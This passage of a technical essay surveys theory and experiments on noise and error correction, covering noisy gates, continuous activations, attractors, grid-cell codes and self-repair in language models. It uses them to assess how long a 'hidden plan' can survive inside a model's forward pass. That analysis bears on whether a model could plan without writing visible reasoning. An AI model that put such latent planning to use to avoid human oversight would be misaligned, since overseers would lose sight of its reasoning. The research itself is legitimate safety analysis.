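The constructions that reach the exact thresholds need errors to cancel in the right proportions, so Hajek and Weller describe their gates as "reliably unreliable". *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible* (Unger, 2010) shows that, for some error rate below 8.9%, a designer can compute anything if all gates fail equally often, but almost nothing if an adversary may make some of the gates perfect. This matters for any system whose parts differ in quality. The main result still holds, because reliable computation remains possible at some lower, constant error rate even if the adversary can adapt the failures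 to the data passing through the gates.

### How information survives a long path

The voting argument shows that one method stops working at a certain noise level. *Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (Evans and Schulman, 1999) shows that every method must stop working at some noise level, for circuits as well as formulas. The proof measures how much information a noisy gate lets through, using *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. An output that always equals a random input bit reveals one bit about it, and an output unrelated to the input reveals none.

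Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works through the proof in detail. Its first step is that a noisy gate passes on at most a fraction

$$c = (1-2e)^2$$

of the information about an earlier bit. At an error rate of 1%, this is 96%. After a chain of 100 such gates, at most 1.8% of a bit is left, which fits the bit that was wrong 43% of the time.

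The second step takes account of the fact that information can travel by several paths at once. The output can reveal no more about an input than the sum of what could arrive along each path separately, and a path through $d$ gates contributes at most $c^d$. If each gate has at most $k$ inputs, a circuit that is $d$ gates deep has at most $k^d$ full-length paths. When $ck$ is at least 1, shorter paths can't raise the sum, so the total over all inputs is at most

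$$(ck)^d$$

If $ck$ is exactly 1, this equals 1 at any depth, and with more noise the total can only be lower. All the inputs together then have to share a single bit. With a thousand inputs, there is at least one about which the output reveals no more than a thousandth of a bit, so the circuit cannot reliably compute a function that depends on all of them. If $ck$ is greater than 1, the number of paths can grow faster than the information on each path decays. Reliable computation of large functions therefore requires $ck > 1$, which is the same as

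$$e < \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

With one input per gate, the bound is zero, so a long chain of copies tolerates no noise. This is the situation premise 4 describes. With three inputs per gate, the bound is 21.1%, above the exact threshold of 16.7% for formulas. With 4,096 inputs, the number for a neuron that takes 4,096 activations, the bound is 49.2%.

That last figure is close to what is achievable. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact threshold for formulas built from k-input gates, for any odd k. It matches Sun's calculation of the noise level beyond which a single majority gate no longer reduces errors. For 4,097 inputs, his approximation gives about 49.0%. But a gate can tolerate this much noise only if a great many of its inputs carry copies of the same bit. The model also assumes that a gate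 with thousands of inputs fails no more often than one with three. The theorem therefore rules out almost nothing for a network this wide, which has plenty of room for redundancy, but these two conditions mean that the bound isn't an estimate of how much noise a transformer can tolerate.

*Oversquashing in GNNs through the lens of information contraction and graph expansion* (Banerjee, Karhadkar and colleagues, 2022) applies the same bound to graph neural networks, which pass messages between connected points such as the atoms of a molecule. These networks often fail on tasks that depend on distant points, in some cases with only four layers. Banerjee and colleagues compare the networks' layers to noisy gates but call this a rough analogy. The networks lose information because they squeeze messages from a rapidly growing neighbourhood into a vector of fixed size, not because random errors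 accumulate.

### What correction costs

Correction takes time and extra gates, but the number of extra gates grows slowly. Every further 1,200 wires make a bundle ten times as reliable, so the bundles only have to grow with the logarithm of the number of operations. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) reports that no function needs more than a logarithmic factor of extra gates, and that some need at least that much. For "almost all" functions, in a certain technical sense, a constant factor is enough.

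One function that needs the logarithmic factor of extra gates is parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd and 0 otherwise. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved this in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, after finding that an older proof was not entirely correct. Roughly, the reason is that flipping any one input changes the answer, so the circuit must read every input correctly. If only a few gates read each input, then among many inputs there will probably be one whose gates all fail at once. The number of gates reading each input therefore has to grow with the number of inputs.

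Time matters more for hidden plans, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Hajek and Weller compare the bounds for three-input gates with an error rate of 0.1%. Under Feder's lower bound, some functions require at least 0.2% of all stages to go to correction. The construction that Hajek and Weller trace back to von Neumann uses about 31%. Under the formula that Sun derives from Evans and Schulman, the minimum is closer to 0.4%, still far below 31%.

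If each of the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B counted as one stage, correction that used 31% of the stages would take up about 29 layers and leave 65 for the plan. At this error rate, 91% of 94-step plans would finish without correction, so the benefit may not justify the steps it uses in such a short computation. Correction becomes necessary when errors are frequent or when a model can run for many more steps. It can remove an error limit, but in a network of fixed depth it leaves fewer steps for the plan.

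Evans and Pippenger also estimate that the number of correction stages needed after each computing gate grows without bound as the error rate approaches the 8.9% threshold. A system just below the threshold could in principle compute anything, but it would spend nearly all of its time on correction.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems show that premise 2, a chance of corruption at every step, does not by itself limit the length of a plan. Every sufficiently long computation fails if the error rate is above a threshold, but below that threshold there is no maximum length, provided the amount of redundancy can grow with the logarithm of the length.

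A network of fixed size, however, can't increase its redundancy. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, notes that $n$ unreliable cells can't hold even one bit for longer than a time exponential in $n$. So such a network has a time limit, but with enough redundant parts that limit can be far longer than any plan people worry about.

Von Neumann had to assume that errors never affect the intricate wiring between his gates. Gács removed this assumption by designing a row of identical cells, each connected only to its neighbours. The structure that corrects errors is stored only as data in the cells, so errors can damage it too, but the cells continually rebuild it. Such a row can carry out computations of any size if each cell fails rarely enough.

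Two other assumptions are harder to do without. One is that errors are independent, or nearly so. Gács needs only a weaker condition, that the chance of a whole group of cells failing together shrinks exponentially with the size of the group, but this still rules out frequent joint failures, which voting can't correct. If three copies are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time. If one tenth of the errors hit all three copies at once, the majority is wrong at least 0.1% of the time, and adding more copies with the same weakness would not help. With a joint failure rate of 0.1% per step, half of all plans would fail within 693 steps, the same as with no correction and a 0.1% error rate.

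Von Neumann called his assumption about errors unrealistic, since a gate's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. He also warned that if a machine with feedback doesn't shuffle its wires, an error can return to the gate that made it and become permanent. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues found that planting mistakes in a model's written work made further mistakes more likely. We would have to measure whether errors inside a forward pass are independent. The theorems also concern bits, whereas activations are continuous and can be slightly wrong.

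The remaining assumption is that someone has designed the circuit to correct errors. The designer decides which wires carry copies of the same bit, where the votes take place and how often to repeat them. The theorems establish that a reliable circuit exists, and their proofs show how to build one, but they don't imply that a network trained for some other purpose will contain one. If training doesn't produce both redundant copies and a way to compare them, the network behaves like the chain of copying gates, and Premise 4 holds for it even at error rates far below every threshold.

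## Noise in continuous states and what it does to memory

A logic gate's output is either right or wrong, but an activation can be off by any amount. A number that should be 1 when the latent state holds "Hazel" might come out as 0.97. That error is harmless by itself, but such errors can grow from step to step until a later layer reads "Fern" instead. Majority voting doesn't carry over directly, because three slightly different real numbers have no majority. Whether the results about gates apply to activations depends on how continuous errors grow and whether a network can remove them.

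### How noise adds up

The theorem of Zou and colleagues on compounding errors covers models that pass their vectors on without emitting a token. Let $h_k$ be the latent state after step $k$, a list of $d$ numbers, and let $f$ be the rule that turns one state into the next. At every step, noise shifts each number by a random amount from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The error $E_k$ is the difference between the noisy state and the state $h^*_k$ that the same steps would have produced without noise:

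$$E_k = f(h_{k-1}) - f(h^*_{k-1}) + \text{new noise}$$

So two things happen at each step: $f$ stretches or shrinks the old error, and new noise arrives. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of $f$ is the largest factor by which $f$ stretches the distance between any two states. The old error therefore grows at most by a factor of $L$, and its square by $L^2$. The new noise has an average squared length of $d\sigma^2$. It is independent of the old error and points in no preferred direction, so on average the squares simply add:

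$$\text{average } \|E_k\|^2 \;\le\; L^2 \cdot \text{average } \|E_{k-1}\|^2 + d\sigma^2$$

Starting from zero error, $M$ steps give at most $d\sigma^2(1 + L^2 + L^4 + \dots + L^{2(M-1)})$, which sums to

$$d\sigma^2\,\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}$$

When $L$ is 1, every term in the sum is 1, so the total is $M d\sigma^2$. The table gives the result in multiples of $d\sigma^2$, the noise from one step.

| $L$ | After 6 steps | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
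|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 27 | 904 million |

When $L$ is above 1, the total grows exponentially. At 1, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Below 1, it never exceeds $d\sigma^2/(1-L^2)$, because at that level each step removes as much old error as the new noise adds.

Zou and colleagues state the formula as an equality, although they prove only the inequality. Equality would require $f$ to multiply the size of every error by exactly $L$. Since $L$ is the worst case over all pairs of states, an $L$ above 1 allows exponential growth but doesn't imply it.

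Zou and colleagues also write that "error still accumulates" when $L$ is 1 or less. This can be true at 1 but is misleading below 1. With $L = 0.9$, the total reaches 99% of its ceiling by step 22, and a thousand further steps add almost nothing. Two other papers describe the same mathematics correctly. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026), which concerns networks that predict how an environment will change, treats the recurrence as standard and notes that the effect of the disturbances levels off when $L$ is below 1. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) gives the same three cases and presents them as upper bounds. Elsewhere in their paper, Zou and colleagues assume that latent states settle towards a point or a bounded region, and they report seeing this over six steps. Errors inside a bounded region can't grow exponentially for long.

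Errors that point the same way at every step can build up faster than random ones. At $L = 1$, independent errors partly cancel, so after 100 steps the typical error is only ten times that of one step. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) gives an example of errors that don't cancel, from a model that carries out an algorithm step by step. The exact algorithm never changes one number in the state, so if the model adds the same small error to that number at each step, nothing corrects it, and after 100 steps the number is off by 100 times that error. The answer may still be right, depending on how later stages use the number. A model that runs the same layers repeatedly could well repeat an error in this way.

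Zou and colleagues tested their theorem on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to take six latent steps before answering. When they added Gaussian noise at every step, accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell even at the lowest noise levels. A version that reasoned in writing kept its accuracy until the noise passed a certain level, then got worse quickly. This shows that tokens remove small errors, but it is weak evidence that errors accumulate. The researchers varied the size of the noise but not the number of steps, so noise that did all its damage in a single step could produce the same curve. The comparison also favoured the written version, because the noise entered just before the model chose each token. Unless a token changed, the activations that later tokens read stayed clean. On logic puzzles, the same noise did the latent version much less harm.

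### Why shrinking every difference erases the message

A network needs more than a rule that shrinks all differences between states. Such a rule keeps $L$ below 1, so errors level off, but it shrinks the difference between the states for "Hazel" and "Fern" along with the noise.

Suppose a single number stores the town. Its values for Hazel and Fern start out 100 units apart, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise added per step. Each step multiplies the number by $L$. At the end, a reader picks the town whose noise-free value is nearer, so a mistake requires noise larger than half the distance between the two values. After 100 steps, we have:

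| $L$ | Distance between Hazel and Fern | Typical noise | Half the distance divided by the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 2.3 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 million | 30,000 | 23 |

The rule with the least noise loses the message first. With $L = 0.9$, the reader is wrong about 15% of the time by step 29 and is guessing by step 100. With $L = 1.1$, the error grows exponentially, but the town stays perfectly readable because the distance between the two values grows just as fast. That growth can't continue indefinitely, since the stored number grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps and would soon exceed any range a network can use. Still, we can't judge whether a plan survives from the size of the error, which is what the theorem bounds, without comparing it to the distance between the states that the network must tell apart.

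In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) studied trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. In one task, each item rearranged three objects, and the network had to report which of the six possible orders they were in after every item. The researchers divided the typical scatter among states that represented the same order by the smallest distance between the average states of two orders. In the runs that eventually failed, this ratio was typically about 1 when accuracy dropped below 90%. The step at which the ratio first passed one half also predicted how long the network would last before failing, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales.

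### Several attractors

A network can shrink the noise and keep the message if it shrinks only small differences between states. To do this, it needs several *attractors*, states it returns to after a small disturbance. An attractor's *basin* is the set of states that lead back to it. If the towns Hazel and Fern each have an attractor, a slightly corrupted "Hazel" moves back towards the clean one, and the states for the two towns stay distinct.

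An *affine* rule, which multiplies the state by fixed weights and adds a constant, can't keep two stored states fixed and also correct every small error in them. In one dimension, such a rule has the form $f(h) = ah + b$. If it leaves both $+1$ and $-1$ unchanged, then $a + b = 1$ and $-a + b = -1$, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The rule then leaves every other number unchanged too, including a slightly wrong one such as 0.9. Chung and colleagues prove that, in general, an affine rule that returns every stored state exactly to itself can't shrink any error along the directions that separate those states.

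We can remove the obstacle by adding the nonlinear function tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range between $-1$ and 1. The rule $f(h) = \tanh(2h)$ has attractors at about $0.96$ and $-0.96$. If noise pushes a state down to 0.66, the rule moves it to 0.87, then 0.94, then 0.95. Near either attractor, each step cuts the error to about a sixth, so the accumulated noise stays close to that of a single step. Near zero, the rule doubles differences, so if small errors push a state past zero, it ends up at the other attractor.

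Because of that doubling near zero, this rule has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The formula of Zou and colleagues then allows the squared error to reach 350,000 times the noise of one step after ten steps. The actual figure for small noise near an attractor is about 1.03. This mismatch is unavoidable because a rule that keeps two attractors in place must preserve the distance between them. If it shrinks differences near both, it has to stretch some differences in between. Every memory of this kind therefore has a Lipschitz constant above 1, the case for which the theorem gives its worst bound.

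Networks can learn such rules through training. Chung and colleagues trained thirteen types of recurrent network on sequences of up to 60 items and tested them on up to 1,000. The two types whose update was nonlinear in the state stayed at least 90% accurate up to the longest test on all three main tasks. On the task with three objects, most of the types whose update was affine in the state failed at shorter lengths, and some never learned the task, although one with two layers stayed accurate up to 1,000 items.

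The researchers also pushed the states off course at step 20 and measured how the error changed. In the nonlinear networks, it shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It also shrank in some affine networks, including Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, but only because the whole state fades in those networks. In another type of affine network, the error grew enormously, but a one-layer version still lasted for 500 items on the three-object task because the distances between its stored states grew too.

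This is a counterexample to premise 3, that nothing inside a network restores a corrupted state. However, these networks are small, and the results are the best from a search over settings and random seeds. Chung and colleagues also say that their analysis doesn't apply to attention. The finding that correction takes little nonlinearity does carry over to transformers. The researchers replaced tanh with several other functions, including ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and is common in neural networks. Each version also lasted for 1,000 items. Rescaling the whole state to a standard size, as transformers do between layers, wasn't enough by itself.

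If a transformer layer adds nothing to the running total, any error in the total stays unchanged, which is the case $L = 1$. To correct the error, a layer would have to add the nearest clean state minus the current one. The architecture allows this because every layer contains nonlinear neurons, but it doesn't happen automatically.

### How long a stored symbol lasts

Even with attractors, a large enough disturbance can push a state into the wrong basin. How often this happens depends on the *margin* $m$, the distance from a stored value to the edge of its basin.

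A network can store a symbol as a number whose permitted values are evenly spaced, $2m$ apart. At each step, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ shifts the number, and the network then rounds it to the nearest permitted value. Rounding restores the original value unless the noise exceeds $m$ in either direction. The last column shows the result when the network rounds only at the end.

| $m/s$ | Chance of losing the symbol per step | Half of runs have failed by step | Without rounding, half of final readings are wrong by step |
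|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 22 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 in 370 | 256 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 in 15,800 | 10,900 | 35 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1.2 million | 55 |
| 6 | 1 in 507 million | 350 million | 79 |

Rounding turns continuous noise into a small probability $p$ of a definite error per step, so the compounding formula applies again. But $p$ falls steeply as the ratio of the margin to the noise's standard deviation rises. Raising that ratio from 5 to 6 makes the symbol last about 290 times as long, compared with less than 1.5 times as long without rounding. A plan with one step for each of the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B would succeed 78% of the time at a ratio of 3 and 99.4% of the time at a ratio of 4. An error limit in continuous states is therefore very sensitive to how noisy those states are, and a modest improvement from better training could remove it.

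A single number between $-1$ and 1 can represent two values with a wide margin between them, but not 100,000. A network can instead store a token, which carries about 17 bits, in 17 numbers that are each either $-1$ or 1. Any of the 17 could flip, but at a margin-to-noise ratio of 5, half of the runs would still last about 140,000 steps without a flip.

A network can also widen the margin relative to the noise by averaging several copies before it rounds. Averaging $N$ copies with independent noise divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$. Seven copies raise the ratio of margin to noise from 2 to just over 5, which extends the time until half of the runs fail from 15 steps to more than a million. As with majority votes, this works only if the copies don't all err in the same direction.

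### What analog noise rules out

Two theorems from the 1990s are often relevant to what noisy neural networks can't do. They concern networks that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it.

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen prove that, under three conditions, a *finite automaton* can do whatever a network with noisy continuous states does, however small the noise is and however long the network computes. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, whose next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol. The theorem assumes that the network's states lie in a bounded region, that noise spreads each state over a reasonably smooth distribution, and that the network answers correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed amount, on strings of every length.

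Noise makes nearby states of a neural network indistinguishable, so a bounded region can hold only a limited number of distinguishable states. A network with this limit can't check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth, because it would need an unlimited count of the open ones. But its limited memory doesn't limit the number of steps it can take. For example, an automaton with two states can work out whether a string of a million digits contains an odd number of 1s.

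Maass and Orponen also prove a converse for noise that never exceeds a fixed size. For every finite automaton over a two-symbol alphabet, there is some noise level below which a recurrent network can recognize the same strings without error. Noise that always stays below the margin $m$ never moves a symbol out of its basin. They add that how far noise moves a state is a poor measure of how much harm it does. Noise that turns $x$ into roughly $-x$ can be less harmful than noise that moves $x$ slightly but unpredictably, because a later step can undo a predictable change.

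Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and this makes the limits much stricter. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, determine exactly what recurrent networks can recognise when the noise is Gaussian or similarly wide-ranging. If $U$ is the alphabet and $U^*$ is the set of all strings, the network can recognise a set of strings if and only if that set has the form

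$$E_1 \cup U^*E_2$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are finite sets of strings. In words, the network may treat a finite list of strings individually, but for all others the answer can depend only on the last few symbols. Mathematicians call these sets *definite languages*. A network with Gaussian noise can therefore recognise the strings that end in 0 but not those that begin with 0, because that would mean holding one bit for an unlimited time. It can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd in strings of every length either, although a network with small bounded noise can.

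The proof gives an upper limit on how long the bit can last. At each step, wide-ranging noise gives the network at least a probability $c$ of landing in a state that doesn't depend on its previous state. Each step therefore erases at least a fraction $c$ of the remaining difference between two histories. If the answer must be right at least 75% of the time, a symbol can matter for at most about $0.69/c$ steps, the same expression as in the compounding formula of premise 4. But $c$ can be tiny. If ten neurons have independent noise and each has a one in ten chance of landing in a state that doesn't depend on its past, $c$ is one in ten billion and the limit is about seven billion steps.

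Neither theorem restricts finite plans. Both are about one fixed network that has to handle strings of unlimited length, and any collection of strings up to a given length, even a million symbols, is a finite set that fits into $E_1$. A finite automaton can easily handle the routes through a map with 16 towns. Maass and Sontag also prove that any *feedforward* network of simple threshold units can be made to withstand the noise, to any desired reliability, without adding units. In a feedforward network, signals only move forward through a fixed number of layers, as in a single forward pass.

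The method multiplies all the weights and thresholds by a large factor, so that the signals are much larger than the noise. This works because the noise in the model stays the same size when the signals grow. If the errors in a real network grow in proportion to its activations, amplification doesn't help, and the network would need wider relative margins or redundant copies instead.

### Codes for networks of noisy neurons

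Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* that neurons with continuous outputs have a noise threshold, as gates do. In their model, every neuron's output has Gaussian noise, and connections sometimes fail and transmit zero.

Majority voting is easy to adapt to failed connections. Zlokapa and colleagues replace the vote with a *median*, the middle of three values, which four ReLU neurons can compute. If one copy has dropped to zero and the other two agree, the median is still right. This construction works as long as each neuron fails less than about 3.7% of the time.

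Gaussian noise is harder to correct because it makes every copy slightly wrong, so the median is slightly wrong too. Repeating a value $N$ times reduces the noise only to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so making a real number ten times as precise takes 100 times as many neurons, and a thousand times as precise takes a million times as many. If the network must preserve arbitrary real numbers, plain repetition takes too many neurons to count as fault tolerance.

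The solution comes from *grid cells*, neurons that help mammals track their location. Each group of grid cells responds at regularly spaced places, so it indicates where the animal is within an interval but not which interval. Several groups with different spacings together identify the location. Zlokapa and colleagues use the same idea to store a value from a fixed list. For each spacing, they divide the value by the spacing and keep only the fractional part, called the *phase*.

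Suppose the permitted values are 0, 100, 200 and 300 and the spacings are 11, 13 and 17. The value 100 then has the phases 0.09, 0.69 and 0.88. If noise turns these into 0.15, 0.65 and 0.95, the decoder compares them with the phases of each permitted value. It adds up a score of 1 for every perfect match and less for a poorer one, down to $-1$ for the worst:

| Permitted value | Its phases | Score for the noisy phases |
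|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.09, 0.69, 0.88 | 2.81 |
| 200 | 0.18, 0.38, 0.76 | 1.28 |
| 300 | 0.27, 0.08, 0.65 | -0.51 |

The decoder selects 100, and the network encodes that value again, which removes the noise. As the number of spacings increases, the expected score of the right value grows in proportion to that number, while the random scores of the wrong values grow only with its square root, so the chance of a mistake falls exponentially. Like rounding, this works because the network has to choose from a list of permitted values. The decoder and encoder are also made of noisy neurons, which the proof takes into account.

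The resulting theorem says that noisy neurons can carry out a logical formula of $N$ gates with a total error probability of at most $\epsilon$, using on the order of

$$N\log(N/\epsilon)$$

neurons, even when each neuron has a limited number of inputs. The noise and the failure rate of the connections must both be below fixed thresholds. The logarithm keeps the cost low. With a permitted error of 1%, going from a thousand gates to a million requires only about 1.6 times as many neurons per gate. If neurons may have any number of inputs, the network can tolerate Gaussian noise of any size, though the number of neurons rises exponentially with the square of the noise.

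Zlokapa and colleagues also compare two ways of building a gate that works with the signals $-1$ and 1. A gate that first rounds its inputs tolerates noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.74, where its error rate reaches 8.9%, the threshold for NAND gates. The correcting stages stop working at a standard deviation of 0.39 if the gate instead applies a smooth formula to the unrounded inputs. Continuous parts can therefore correct errors without a rounding step, but they tolerate less noise.

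With ten spacings and 3,000 copies of each, the construction tolerates noise of about 1.4 and a connection failure rate of about 70%. The researchers estimate that real neurons have noise of about 0.5 and a failure rate of about 50%, both within those limits. They conclude that the known codes would be enough for reliable computation, but that only experiments can show whether brains compute this way. The same caution applies to language models, because this theorem, like those about gates, assumes that errors are independent and that someone designed the system.

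## Errors inside trained networks and how far the networks correct them

Noisy gates fail at random, but the forward pass of a trained network is nearly deterministic. If layer 2 produces "Fern" instead of "Hazel" on one map, it will almost certainly do so again the next time the network runs on that map.

An error in such a network is the difference between the latent state it reaches and the one it would have reached by executing the same steps correctly. The error probability in premise 2 must then be the fraction of inputs, across all maps and all wordings of the question, on which a step goes wrong. Whether these errors accumulate like independent coin tosses depends on where they come from.

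### Five sources of error

| Source | What could happen to "Hazel" | Would copies of the step share the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | the numbers that store it come out slightly too high or too low | rarely |
| Interference | other features in overlapping directions distort the reading | not if the copies use different directions |
| Imperfect learning | the look-up returns "Fern" on certain maps | yes, if the copies learned the same flawed rule |
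| Unfamiliar inputs | a layer receives a state unlike any in training and responds badly | yes, if they read the same state |
| Overwriting | a later layer cancels the result before another layer has used it | often, though a copy at another token's position may survive |

*Rounding* is the smallest of these. Many language models use numbers in the bfloat16 format, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding changes a number by at most 0.4%. The direction depends on digits that have nothing to do with the plan, so the errors look random. If a 94-layer model rounded its running total twice per layer and nothing removed the errors, each number would typically end up about 3% off, which is very little compared with the gap between $-1$ and 1. Rounding is also the main reason two runs differ, since parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order.

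*Interference* comes from superposition, which means storing more features in a layer than it has neurons. The features can't all have perpendicular directions, so reading one picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, typically overlap by 1.6%. If 100 other features of equal strength are active, their overlaps partly cancel and distort the reading by about 16%. A feature that is either 0 or 1 can still be read correctly until the distortion reaches 50%, about three times that. The distortion is fixed for any one input, but it changes with the set of active features, so across inputs it behaves much like noise. Storing copies of a feature in other directions would make its reading more reliable, but each copy would also interfere with the other features.

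*Imperfect learning* produces systematic errors. The road network of Brinkmann and colleagues got 0.3% of new maps wrong, and it would get the same maps wrong every time. Even look-ups with separate weights can fail on the same inputs if they learned from the same examples.

*Unfamiliar inputs* also cause systematic errors, and the size of these errors depends on how far the input is from the training data. A hidden plan can create unfamiliar inputs for later layers. If the state after layer 10 is slightly wrong in a way that never occurred in training, layer 11 has not been trained to handle it.

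*Overwriting* is systematic too, because the weights and the input determine what a layer cancels. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compared the running total before and after each layer and found that it changed less per layer in larger models. A single layer of a large model therefore seldom removes much of the total, but this measure doesn't show whether the part it removed was still needed.

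### Why copies can't outvote a shared mistake

As with gates, voting can't correct a mistake that all the copies share. If seven copies that should hold "Hazel" all come from a look-up that returns "Fern" on this map, voting returns Fern. Rounding to the nearest permitted town doesn't help either, because Fern is a permitted town. Only a different computation could catch the mistake, such as a check that the finished route starts in Alder.

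Copies may also share only part of their errors, and averaging them removes only the noise that differs between them. Suppose a stored symbol's margin is twice the noise, so that half of all runs lose it by step 15. If half of the noise's variance (its average squared size) is common to all copies, averaging cannot reduce the noise below 71% of its original level, however many copies there are. The margin then stays below about 2.8 times the noise.

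| Share of the variance common to all copies | Half of runs have failed by step, with 7 copies | With unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.7 million | never |
| 10% | 24,000 | 2.7 billion |
| 50% | 85 | 148 |
| 100% | 15 | 15 |

Noise shared between the copies does limited harm when it is a small part of the total, but when it makes up half of the variance, even unlimited copies make the symbol last only ten times as long. The table's figures are also for shared noise that is new at every step, whereas a flawed look-up makes the same mistake whenever the same case comes up.

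### Removing a part of the network

Some of the early evidence that language models compensate for internal damage came from removing parts of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the score of the token the model had originally favoured. They knew how much the layer had contributed directly to that score, so they could predict how far it would fall if the rest of the model did not compensate.

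The favoured token's score fell by much less. When they removed attention in the middle of the stack, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Part of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late blocks of neurons that normally lower the favoured token's score and now lowered it less.

Those late blocks may not be repairing anything. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one part of a network adds $x$ to a token's score and a later part reacts by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. An observer would conclude that the network had repaired 70% of the damage, although nothing restored the missing result.

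Rushing and Nanda removed single *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, from models processing ordinary text. They found compensation in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token for the same head, sometimes exceeding the damage. One cause was the rescaling that a model applies to its running total before it calculates the scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. On average, this alone offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They caution that other cases of compensation may also be side effects of putting a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

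They also had the impression that heads with very basic functions, such as looking up the previous token, were not repaired. The road network relies on such a look-up in its first layer. Self-repair is therefore weak evidence against premise 3. The experiments measured the score of the next token, which can recover even if the network never recovers "Hazel".

### Plateaus around familiar states

Small disturbances resemble errors more closely than deleting a whole component does. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, reasoned that if a network corrects small errors, slight changes to its early activations should hardly affect the output, and only larger changes should matter. They called the range of changes that hardly affect the output an *activation plateau* and found such plateaus in GPT-2 Small. Lee (2024) later showed that some baselines in the report were flawed,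 but those belonged to separate experiments on which directions of change matter most.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of their examples pairs "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very". They moved the last token's activations after the first layer from one version to the other in 50 steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the result had moved. The result barely changed at first, jumped to the other version somewhere in the middle, and then barely changed again.

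Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Models with random weights showed almost no jump, so the plateaus come from training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. When the two prompts meant nearly the same thing, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the smallest Qwen2 model's output changed gradually, as if both prompts belonged to one region.

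These regions look like the basins of attractors, but a flat output could also mean that the disturbance survives in the activations and has no effect on the next token. *Activation Plateaus*, from a 2025 research fellowship, reports measurements inside GPT-2 Large that help distinguish these explanations. The plateaus were already visible in the running total, and they became flatter with each layer. Holding the output of the neuron blocks constant while varying the input eliminated the plateaus, but doing the same with attention made little difference. A version of the model without the usual rescaling still had plateaus, so rescaling is not necessary for them.

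The neuron blocks therefore make a slightly disturbed state relatively more like the nearest clean one. They may do this without subtracting the disturbance, because the running total grows from layer to layer and the similar new contributions added to the disturbed and clean states can be much larger than an old error. This may be enough for a later layer to tell Hazel from Fern, since that depends on the size of the error relative to the distance between the Hazel and Fern states.

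Plateaus seem to depend on where the disturbance starts. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations out of features they had extracted from the model. These had no plateaus like those around real activations. If this holds generally, a network dampens errors around the states it normally produces, but dampens them less once a plan has drifted into an unusual state.

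### Layers that undo each other

More recent evidence comes from undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the running total with what the next layer adds. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two contributions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and $-1$ if they are opposite. Over about 100,000 tokens, it averaged about $-0.2$ for neighbouring layers in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). Random contributions of 4,096 numbers each would almost never produce a value below $-0.1$. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

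In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%. To test whether the later layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues doubled the earlier layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, and the later layer opposed it more strongly.

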